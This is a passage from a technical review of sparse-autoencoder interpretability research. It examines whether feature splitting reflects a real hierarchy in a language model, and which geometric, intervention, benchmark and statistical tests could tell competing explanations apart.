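Suppose four latents represent two dog breeds and two cat breeds. Each latent's vector is the sum of a species direction and a breed direction, and all these directions are equally long and at right angles to each other. If distance is one minus the cosine, breeds of the same species are 0.5 apart and breeds of different species are 1 apart. Pairing the breeds by species and adding the distances within the pairs gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, while the other two pairings each give $1 + 1 = 2$. The two largest sums are equal, so the distances fit a tree.

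Suppose the four latents represent a red triangle, a red square, a blue triangle and a blue square. Latents that share a colour or a shape are 0.5 apart, and those that share neither are 1 apart. Pairing by colour gives a sum of 1, pairing by shape also gives 1, and the remaining pairing gives 2. The two largest sums, 2 and 1, differ, so no tree fits. The last column of the table shows the case where the colour directions are twice as long as the shape directions.

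| | Dog and cat breeds | Colours and shapes | Colours and shapes, colour stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three sums | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.4, 1.6, 2 |
| Gap between the two largest | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Cophenetic correlation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Cost of the best pairing | 2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Cost of the next best | 4 | 6 | 7.2 |

The cophenetic correlations use average linkage, which joins groups by the average distance between their members, and the costs use cosine similarity. Clustering returns a tree in all three cases. With equal strengths, the costs tie because colour and shape divide the latents equally well. With stronger colours, neither property includes the other, but the correlation is nearly perfect and the best pairing is clear, so only the four-point condition still shows that the tree does not fit.

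But passing that condition is not enough to establish a taxonomy. Four unrelated latents at right angles pass, with sums of 2, 2 and 2. Four points in a row, such as positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, also pass, with sums of 2, 4 and 4. A chain is a tree, so character counts could pass if distance is measured along their curve. Four equally spaced points on a ring fail.

These scores therefore need a baseline from latents with no hierarchy. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so they almost satisfy the four-point condition. Meeting the condition is useful evidence only when the smallest of the three sums is much lower than the other two. Cophenetic correlation also needs a baseline, because clustering fits the tree to the same distances used to score it. Even three arbitrary distances of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 give a correlation of 0.87.

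Grandien and colleagues avoided much of this problem by building their graphs from firing patterns and comparing them with the similarity of the images that activate each latent. They replaced the merging height with the depth of the closest shared ancestor. On CLIP, the correlation was 0.19 for TopK, 0.22 and 0.25 for the two Matryoshka designs, and 0.08 for the H-SAE. These values are low, but a two-level graph can only separate siblings from other pairs, so it cannot capture finer differences in similarity.

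### Comparison with human taxonomies

Latents can also be compared with a human-made taxonomy. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv2 latents with the part of WordNet that organises ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each latent, they listed the classes on which it fires and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. Coverage is the share of that category's classes on which the latent fires.

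Across all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE latents had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors. A latent that fires on only one class automatically scores 1, so the clearer evidence comes from layer 36, where 90 latents covered a whole category of several classes, such as woodwind instruments, warships, or sharks and rays. Some categories are easy to match because they are small. ImageNet has only two classes of whale, for example. The measure can also be too strict. If the whale latent also fired on submarines, the smallest category containing both would include much of ImageNet, and the latent's coverage would fall almost to zero.

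DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so these matches are unlikely to come from patterns in text. They could still come from appearance, because whales look alike whether or not the model has a general concept of them. Olson and colleagues also tested latents one at a time. A latent that covers all whales could be a parent, but testing it alone doesn't show whether it fires alongside separate latents for each kind of whale.

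Nava and Wyart found that word co-occurrence statistics already reflect WordNet, so a match between a language model's latents and WordNet may show only that the model's activations preserve those statistics. Comparing the latents with those of a dictionary trained on simple co-occurrence vectors would show how much the model adds.

Some researchers impose a human taxonomy instead of looking for one. In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) stacked three SAEs, one for each level of a small taxonomy, and assigned a latent to every concept. On questions about general concepts that were absent from the SAEs' training, the right latent was the most active one 31.3 percentage points more often than in the best baseline. But they had first fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the same category relations, and a flat SAE with labels for the general concepts identified them equally well. So a taxonomy can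 be read from activations without a hierarchical dictionary, and the success of a supplied tree does not show that the model would have arranged the concepts that way by itself.

A mismatch with a human taxonomy is ambiguous too, because the model may group concepts differently than people do. In one graph from CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" latent with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. WordNet would place billiards far from swimming pools, but CLIP was trained on captions that use the word "pool" for both. A test against WordNet would count this as an error even if the dictionary had recovered CLIP's grouping. If the shared word is the cause, dictionaries trained on DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, should keep billiards and swimming pools apart.

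## Does the model itself use the hierarchy?

A tree of latents can match a human taxonomy and still play no part in how the model produces its output. The training text reflects much of the taxonomy, the activations preserve some of it, and an SAE learns whatever helps reconstruct those activations. To show that the model uses the hierarchy, researchers have to connect the tree to the model's output.

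### A geometry for parents and children

The best-known theory of how this connection might look comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. It concerns the last step of a language model, where the model scores each token $y$ by the dot product of the final activation with an output vector $g(y)$. Adding a vector $v$ to the activation therefore changes the log odds between two tokens by

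$$\Delta \log \frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = v \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

Adding an "animal" vector should make animal words more probable. But it should not change the odds between mammal words and bird words, or the vector would partly represent "mammal" or "bird" as well. From this requirement, Park and colleagues derive two conditions on the vector $\ell_w$ of a parent and the vectors $\ell_z$ and $\ell_{z'}$ of two children:

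$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0, \qquad \ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_{z'}) = 0$$

The first condition means that the "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a part perpendicular to it, as with dogs and labradors earlier. The second means that the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors is also perpendicular to the "animal" vector.

The theory also predicts that sibling categories form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for mammals, birds and fish lay on one line, any step along it that made fish more probable would also change the odds between mammals and birds.

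These right angles appear only after a rescaling that makes the output vectors vary equally in every direction. In the original coordinates, the cosines between parent vectors and child-minus-parent differences were not close to zero. The rescaling method also works only for the last layer. Researchers usually train SAEs on unscaled activations from earlier layers, where the theory does not guarantee that the vector for "dog" is at right angles to the difference between "labrador" and "dog".

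Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. The held-out nouns scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0.

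They also added the difference between two parent vectors to the activation and measured the change in log odds, first for words from the two parent categories and then for words from two child categories. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over pairs of words.

| Parent contrast added | Change for parent words | Child contrast | Change for child words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
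| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

In the first row, the odds of an animal word over a plant word rose about 170-fold, while the odds between reptiles and mammals barely changed on average. But the researchers estimated these vectors from all the words in each category, including the ones they tested, which inflates the effect on parent words. An unrelated direction would also have had about as small an average effect on the child words. After the rescaling, adding any vector of length 1 changes the log odds between two random words by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

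### Right angles in high dimensions

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader objection that the right angles and simplices are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and that random data give similar results.

This objection is strong against two of the predictions. Gemma 2B's output vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The "animal" vector would be nearly perpendicular to the difference between almost any two concepts, whether or not they were animals. Random vectors also form simplices, so "dog", "sandwich" and "running" would form a triangle just as mammals, birds and fish do.

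The prediction about a parent and its own child is harder to satisfy by chance. If the two vectors were unrelated, at right angles and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) would be −0.71. The cosine is zero only if the child's vector contains the whole of the parent's. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, the cosines were far from zero. Some critics had presented a plot as showing "sadness" at right angles to the difference between "sadness" and "joy", although neither emotion includes the other. Park replied that the plot had not used a vector for joy, and calculated a cosine of 0.68 when one was used.

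Yet the method of estimation can produce the right angle by itself. Suppose that a category's vector is simply the average of its words' vectors, and that these are random, with squared length $d$. If all the child's words also belong to the parent, which has $N_w$ words, then

$$\ell_z \cdot \ell_w \approx \frac{d}{N_w} \approx \lVert \ell_w \rVert^2$$

The first condition then holds for any nested sets of words, even meaningless ones. Park and colleagues found the same effect when they shuffled the output vectors. To remove it, they estimated each category from a separate random sample of 70 percent of its words, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all the words in its child's. The cosines for the real vectors stayed close to zero, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2.

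That result holds despite the objection, as do the scores on held-out words and the similarity between siblings such as "bird" and "mammal", which disappears when the vectors are shuffled. Gemma's output vectors therefore reflect WordNet more than random vectors would. But Nava and Wyart showed that word co-occurrence alone can produce hierarchical geometry, so this geometry is weak evidence that the model uses a hierarchy in its computation.

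### Dictionaries trained on the output

Another approach is to change what the dictionary learns. An ordinary SAE reduces its reconstruction error by representing any variation in the activations, including variation that later layers ignore. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead. They put the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ in place of the activation, ran the rest of the model, and minimised

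$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term measures how far the new next-token probabilities $\hat y$ are from the original probabilities $y$. If labradors and poodles differ only in ways that later layers don't use, this loss doesn't reward the dictionary for representing the difference. A second version also penalises errors in the activations of later layers, so that the model computes its output in a similar way to before.

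The table compares three dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, all of which began with 46,080 latents. The last column shows how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Training target | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
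| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-trained dictionaries needed about half as many active latents as the ordinary SAE for similar performance. Their latents were also less similar to one another. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 lower than in the ordinary SAE for the output-only version, and 0.04 lower for the version that also tracked later layers.

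Braun and colleagues take this as a sign of less splitting. The smaller difference is probably more reliable, because the output-only SAE learned quite different latents when they retrained it from another random start. Similarity is also an indirect measure, since a true child's vector can be nearly perpendicular to its parent's.

Some individual latents support the same reading. The ordinary SAE has separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "Posted by", whereas the latents in the version that tracks later layers fire on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. One exception is a region of latents mostly for the marker between documents, with some for line breaks, where the output-trained SAE has 48 latents and the ordinary one has two. Training on the output also still includes a sparsity penalty, so one latent for "dog" and "labrador" together can incur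 a smaller penalty than two.

The largest contrast was at layer 10, where one cluster contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE but only two from the output-trained one. The 593 latents all point partly away from the direction in which the activations vary most, but they have no common theme. This direction mainly separates the first token of a passage from the rest. Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component in this direction with values from other passages at every position after the first. This barely changed the output (a KL divergence of 0.01), and changed it less than the same replacement did for any other of the 30 main directions of variation.

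This cluster shows that training with a reconstruction loss can fit hundreds of latents to variation that hardly affects the output. It isn't ordinary feature splitting, because its latents aren't narrower versions of one concept, but narrow latents can arise the same way. Their existence alone is therefore not evidence that the model uses the distinctions between them.

### Splits without an effect

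If exchanging two sibling latents never changes the output, the split between them describes the model's activations but not its computation. The model may still use the parent concept, since it could use "dog" and ignore the breed. An average over web text can also hide a real effect, because the breed may matter in only a few passages.

Makelov and colleagues found ten or more latents for name order in GPT-2 small, but the model seems to need only two values, first or second. These latents are therefore good candidates for a split that has no effect on the model's answers. A direct test would replace one latent's contribution with that of another latent for the same name order. If the answers stayed the same, the two latents would be interchangeable.

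Such tests depend on choosing the right outcome to measure. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B whose decoder vectors favour a coherent group of tokens, such as "frozen", "freezer" and "ice". Zeroing one of these latents changed the score of its main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents with contributions of similar size. But those other latents may affect something else, such as which earlier words the model attends to, so a small effect on one token does not show that a latent is useless.

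The same caution applies to rankings of latents by importance. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) repeatedly trained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, kept the latents with the largest estimated effect on next-token prediction, and ended with a core of 197. The candidates in each round came only from the core and the most general level of the dictionary, so the result doesn't show that a few general latents matter more than the specific ones.

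### Removing parents and children

A real hierarchy should pass a test with two parts. Removing the parent's direction should impair the model on all the children, while removing what is specific to one child should leave its siblings intact. To remove a direction $u$ of length 1 from an activation, researchers subtract the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose a labrador input has the activation $f_1 + f_2$, where $f_1$ represents "dog" and $f_2$ represents what distinguishes labradors from other dogs. If the model uses this hierarchy, removing $f_1$ should make it worse at questions that depend on labradors, poodles and beagles being dogs. Removing $f_2$ should make it worse at questions about what is specific to labradors, but it should still treat them as dogs, and its answers about poodles should not change.

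The geometry of four simple cases shows that this test can go wrong if the structure is not a hierarchy. In the first two, each child is the sum of two equally strong parts at right angles. The third has three unrelated features at right angles, and their average is mistaken for a parent. The fourth has two neighbouring arcs of a circle, each 22.5 degrees from their supposed parent. The table gives the share of an activation's squared length that each removal takes away.

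| Structure | Parent removed: each child | Own part removed: that child | Own part removed: sibling | Own part removed: largest loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of dog | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Red shapes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Three unrelated features | 33% | 67% | 17% | 0% |
| Two arcs of a circle | 85% | 15% | 15% | 85% |

The red shapes pass both parts of the test, although colour and shape do not form a hierarchy. They fail only if researchers also measure effects outside the supposed family, because removing "triangle" damages blue triangles as much as red ones. Removing the average of several features takes something from each of them, even if they are unrelated, so damage to every child is weak evidence of a common parent. On the circle, the parts specific to each of the two arcs lie on the same line, so removing one removes the other.

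Even in a real hierarchy, removing one concept may affect its siblings, though this should be much less than it affects the target. For example, if three breeds' own parts point to the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on "dog", removing one takes away a quarter of the squared length of each of the others. This fraction describes only the activations, and the model's answers may change by more or less.

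Absorption also complicates tests on latents. If a labrador latent has absorbed the dog direction $f_1$, zeroing the latent removes "dog" along with $f_2$. To separate the two, researchers would first have to find the dog direction with a probe and remove it from the latent's decoder vector, as Chanin and colleagues did with the S direction in the latent for "short". Their experiment showed that the model used the S direction, but it did not show how removing either part of the latent affects other words that start with S.

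None of the splitting studies discussed so far appears to have run both parts of the test on a parent latent and its split children.

### Editing a parent

The closest experiment uses directions learned from labelled examples instead of latents. Sakata and colleagues edited an item's direct parent in the model's activations, then asked the model separately about the item's higher ancestors. In one successful case with Llama 3.1 8B, they changed the parent of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia, although the researchers had not edited those relations directly.

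The edits should also leave an ancestor unchanged when the old and new parents share it. For example, if an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, Tokyo should still be in Eastern Asia. On locations, Llama 3.1 8B kept the shared ancestor in 85 percent of cases. When all three levels should have changed, the direct parent changed in 30 percent of cases, the next level in 56 percent and the highest in 63 percent.

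Preserved ancestors are weak evidence by themselves. A cruder method, which averages the activations of a parent's children, preserved them slightly more often but made the required changes in only 12 to 35 percent of cases, so its edits may have been too weak. Siblings could likewise seem intact in a removal test because the removal did very little. The required changes are better evidence because they depend on the direction of the edit. Across five domains, edits to the direct parent succeeded 56 percent of the time with the learned directions and 0.14 percent of the time with random directions of the same size.

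How the higher ancestors change is less clear. The continent changes twice as often as the country, which we would not expect if the model worked upward from the edited parent one level at a time. A simpler explanation is that the "Morocco" direction already contains some of the "Africa" direction, much as a child's vector contains its parent's in the theory of Park and colleagues. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the change passes through each level in turn.

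The results suggest that activations contain information about several levels of a hierarchy and that this information can affect the output, at least in some models and domains. They don't show that the latents produced by splitting correspond to those levels. Researchers could test this by making the same edits with the decoder vectors of sibling latents from a wide dictionary, then checking whether the model's answers about the child concept change while its answers about the parent concept stay the same.

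## Which tests separate the readings?

The four views of feature splitting often predict the same experimental result, and an experiment can only distinguish between views that predict different results. In each column of the table, a dagger marks the cells with matching predictions.

| View | Width grows at fixed L0 | L0 grows at fixed width | Null control | New random seeds | Held-out test, tree against flat | Intervention |
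|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy in the model | Broad latents split † | Parents fire with children † | Little splitting | Same families return † | Tree predicts better † | Removing a parent harms all its children, removing a child spares siblings † |
| Training objective | Broad latents split † | Parents stay missing under an L1 penalty | Much splitting † | No firm prediction | Tree is no better | Swapping siblings often changes nothing |
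| Parents return | Broad latents split † | Parents fire with children † | Splitting fades as L0 grows | Same families return † | Tree predicts better for nested features † | As for hierarchy † |
| Continuous features | Broad latents split † | Fewer pieces per curve | Much splitting if the control keeps the curves † | Cuts move, curve stays | Tree may beat flat †, but a chain or ring beats both | Effects change gradually along the curve |

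The second row shows what to expect if the objective alone causes splitting. Dorrell makes the weaker claim that the objective splits features whether or not they form a hierarchy. That claim predicts nothing in the last two columns.

### Where the predictions differ

All four views predict that broad latents split when width grows at a fixed L0, so the original observation of splitting cannot distinguish between them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) points out that general latents may also drop out for a mechanical reason. If the number of active latents is fixed, each latent that newly fires on an input forces another to stop.

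The width test is more informative when it counts common latents. K-means clustering divides data into a chosen number of groups, which get smaller as that number rises. Peng and colleagues found instead that, in their SAEs, wider dictionaries kept a similar number of common latents and added a longer tail of rare ones. This counts against pure subdivision, although a common latent need not be the parent of any other latent.

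Another variant is to check whether the number of units in use levels off as more become available. Shi and colleagues describe a method that splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into components. The number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied eightfold, whereas the number of units in use in the sparse dictionaries trained for comparison grew with dictionary size. A plateau suggests that the method has found a fixed set of units, but not that those units form a tree.

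Raising L0 at a fixed width separates the views better, provided researchers test more than one kind of SAE. Dorrell's condition for an optimal L1 dictionary does not contain the penalty's weight, so lowering the weight raises L0 but doesn't make nested parents optimal as long as some penalty remains. But in a TopK dictionary, absorption helps only while active latents are scarce, so the objective view also predicts that parents return as $k$ grows. If parents returned in TopK dictionaries but not in L1 dictionaries, the model would probably have the parent features and the L1 penalty would be hiding them.

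Bolik and colleagues' main experiment is a simple test for lost parents. They start with a noun such as "shovel", add up to five adjectives one at a time ("yellow shovel"), and count how many of the noun's original latents stop firing on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a dictionary that keeps general concepts should lose few of these latents. The changes in active latents poorly matched people's judgements of conceptual change. Repeating the test at several values of L0 would show whether the lost latents come back. The test should also include a probe for the noun, because the model itself may represent the longer phrase differently.

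The held-out test should include chains, rings and crossed designs, because a tree can beat a flat model even on a ring.

A test should also penalize complexity. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes judging dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit what they encode. In its toy example, a dictionary can represent two yes-or-no features, A and B, with two latents or with three mutually exclusive ones for A alone, B alone, and both together. The three-latent version always has the lower L0, but it doesn't always have the shorter description.

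| | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Both occur on 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Splitting improves sparsity in both rows, but it shortens the description only when the features are correlated. A description-length criterion would therefore reject some splits that the training objective produces for independent features. It would still accept splits between features that are correlated but not nested, so a shorter description is not evidence of a tree.

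The hierarchical view and the view that parents return share five of the six predictions. They are largely compatible, since the second mainly adds a reason why parents disappear temporarily. The tests are more useful for separating these two views from the other two.

### Calibration on known structures

Before applying such tests to a language model, researchers should try them on synthetic activations with known structure. These should include flat (independent features), crossed, tree-shaped and continuous data, and researchers should record how often the tests report a tree for each type. They should run the whole procedure, including the matching rule, every threshold and the final decision, because a mistake at any stage can produce a false tree.

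The number of runs limits what calibration can establish. Plascencia calculates that if an outcome never occurs in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 13.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 200 runs, the limit falls to 1.5 percent. Suppose a procedure detects a tree in all 20 tree-shaped runs and in none of 20 flat ones. Its true detection rate could still be as low as 86.1 percent and its false positive rate as high as 13.9 percent, so the Bayes factor might be only $0.861/0.139$, or about 6.

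The definition of a split also has to be fixed in advance. Plascencia counted a feature as split if two latents each had a cosine of at least 0.95 with it. This happened in 5 of 20 runs at width 512 and in none at width 256. Such latents are near-duplicates rather than narrower versions of a concept, so counting them would not calibrate a test for hierarchical splitting.

The flat data must match the tree-shaped data in other respects too, including how often features occur. In Plascencia's data, an ordinary feature occurs on one input in 32, while a nested child occurs on one in 1,024. Increasing the share of nested pairs therefore also makes features rarer, and either change could cause a difference between the two conditions.

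*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides synthetic data on a much larger scale, with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child fires only with its parent, at most one child of a given parent fires at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Features across the whole set are also weakly correlated, and about 34 are active on an average input. Training an SAE of the recommended width, 4,096, takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 processor, so 200 calibration runs would take roughly 60 hours.

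Because the true links are known, researchers can measure how many of them a procedure finds, and how width, L0 and correlation affect the result. Any link it finds between two different trees is false, so counting these links gives a partial error rate. The standard version is a poor test of flat data, however, because the features outside the trees are all rarer than those inside. The 4,096 most common features all belong to trees, so an SAE of the recommended width would learn few of the others.

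A better control would switch off the hierarchy, which the software allows. The benchmark already raises each child's sampling rate to compensate for the times its parent is absent, so removing the hierarchy should leave the features' frequencies roughly unchanged. This avoids the problem in Plascencia's design.

The benchmark cannot calibrate tests for continuous features, because every feature in it is a single direction. Calibrating those tests requires separate simulations of circles and other curves. The benchmark also has no later layers that use the activations, so it cannot calibrate interventions on a model's behaviour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that nobody knows what number of features, correlations or hierarchy would match a real language model. They regard passing the benchmark as a minimum requirement. A method that fails on such convenient data is unlikely to work on a real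 model, but a method that passes may still fail on one.

Even on these data, the best SAE design reached an F1 score of only about 0.88 at detecting the true features, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers crowded the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstruction improved and their feature recovery got worse. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the tree a dictionary suggests is correct.

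### How many runs a comparison needs

Measured differences between dictionaries can be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the measures in SAEBench five times on the same Gemma 2 2B dictionary, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The accuracy of probes that use one latent had a standard deviation of 0.009 with the usual five datasets and 0.001 in a version with 113 datasets.

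Targeted probe perturbation, one of the noisiest measures, closely resembles the test of removing a child and checking its siblings. It removes the latents most important for one concept and compares the damage to that concept with the damage to related ones. With 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. On synthetic data, with ten latents removed, the score barely correlated with how well the SAE had recovered the true directions. An intervention test therefore can't rely on this score and needs its own calibration. Chanin did not audit the absorption rate, so its noise needs a separate check.

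Retraining the dictionary adds further variation. Chanin compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three random seeds. On several measures, each of the three seeds favoured a different version. To compare two designs with $S$ runs each, Chanin gives the smallest difference that counts as significant at the 5 percent level as

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

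where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $t$ is the critical value of Student's t-distribution. The last column uses the five-dataset probing score as an example.

| Runs per design | Smallest significant difference | If $s = 0.009$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.27\,s$ | 0.020 |
| 5 | $1.46\,s$ | 0.013 |
| 10 | $0.94\,s$ | 0.008 |
| 20 | $0.64\,s$ | 0.006 |

The paper's text gives $1.6\,s$ for three runs and $1.0\,s$ for five, but its formula yields the larger values shown here. For claims about a design, $s$ should include variation from retraining, so the real thresholds will usually be higher than those in the last column.

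The test would still miss a true difference equal to the threshold about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, researchers need about 6 runs per design if the difference is $2s$, 17 if it is $s$, and 64 if it is half $s$. Most of the comparisons of parent and child latents described earlier used far fewer runs than that.

### Which latents reappear

The seed column of the table concerns individual latents rather than average scores. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order but different random initializations. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent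 reappeared in at most 5 percent.

The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of runs. A split involves a family of latents, a parent and its children, so this figure overstates how often the whole family reappears. If latents reappeared independently at that rate, a parent and its four children would all reappear in about 24 percent of runs. Latents don't reappear independently, so researchers should measure directly how often whole families reappear.

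In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) propose a single score for agreement between runs. They pair off the latents of two dictionaries as well as possible and average the cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language-model activations. The average would also be 0.80 if half the latents matched perfectly and the other half at only 0.6, so it cannot show whether the parents in question are among the stable latents.

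Stability also depends on L0. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80, the share of latents that almost never reappeared rose from 5 to 12 percent. Raising L0 to recover parent latents therefore makes the dictionary less reproducible. Anyone who finds a parent in one run at high L0 should check for it in others. L1 dictionaries were much more stable, with under 1 percent of latents almost never reappearing, but explained less of the variance.

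Unstable latents had less effect on the model's predictions than stable ones and more often responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 percent for stable latents. First-letter tests may therefore rely on some of the least reproducible latents, which is another reason to repeat the tests with concepts such as animals or places.

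Checking whether latents reappear can reveal a problem that is not visible from their readable names. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic explanations could still score well.

Instability across runs is harder to interpret. The unstable latents in different runs spanned much the same subspace, as if each run had found different directions within a shared region. The continuous view predicts this, but separate features can also cause it. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 more confined to a plane, all of them separate directions. The ordinary features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Instability therefore supports a continuous feature only if the activations also fill in the space between the latents.

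### From test results to a verdict

All the rates in this example are invented. Suppose that calibration shows splitting in 95 percent of hierarchical runs and 90 percent of flat ones. It also shows that lost parents return at a higher L0 in 80 percent of hierarchical runs and 10 percent of flat ones. The Bayes factors are

$$K_{\text{split}} = \frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 1.06, \qquad K_{\text{return}} = \frac{0.80}{0.10} = 8$$

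Starting from even odds, each result on its own would change the probability of a hierarchy as follows.

| Result in the real model | Bayes factor | Probability of a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting occurs | 1.06 | 51% |
| No splitting | 0.50 | 33% |
| Parents return | 8 | 89% |
| Parents do not return | 0.22 | 18% |

The return of parent features changes the odds a great deal, while splitting barely changes them and is much harder to calibrate as a test. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing rates of 95 and 90 percent, as for splitting, takes about 430 runs of each kind. About ten of each are enough for rates of 80 and 10 percent, as for the return of parents.

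The factor of 8 compares a hierarchy only with flat data, and the same result can be fairly weak evidence for a hierarchy when other alternatives are included. General latents might also return in crossed data, where "red" and "triangle" could replace "red triangle" once more latents can fire. If they returned in 60 percent of crossed runs and 20 percent of continuous ones, and the flat, crossed and continuous alternatives were equally likely, the average rate without a hierarchy would be 30 percent. The factor would then fall to 2.7, and the probability of a hierarchy to 73 percent.

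It is tempting to multiply the factors from several tests, but this is valid only if the tests are independent under each hypothesis. Suppose that a second return test, on a wider dictionary for the same model, has the same rates of 80 and 10 percent. Multiplying would give a factor of 64 and a probability of 98 percent. But whatever produced a false return in the first test could easily do so again. The correct factor for both results is

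$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid H_1)}{P(E_1 \mid H_0)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H_0)}$$

If, among runs that passed the first test, the second succeeds in 95 percent of the hierarchical ones and 90 percent of the flat ones, the second fraction is only about 1.06. The total is then about 8.4, and the probability stays at 89 percent.

The same error can arise within one dictionary. The same training run produced all of its latents, at the same width and L0, so a setting that favours splitting can affect them all at once. A researcher who treated 100 splits as independent and multiplied their factors of 1.06 would wrongly get a combined factor above 200.

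Researchers can calibrate the tests together instead of multiplying their separate probabilities. They run every test on each synthetic dataset and count how often the exact pattern of results seen in the real model occurs under each kind of structure. This takes far more synthetic runs than calibrating each test separately, because four yes-or-no tests have 16 possible patterns, some of them rare.
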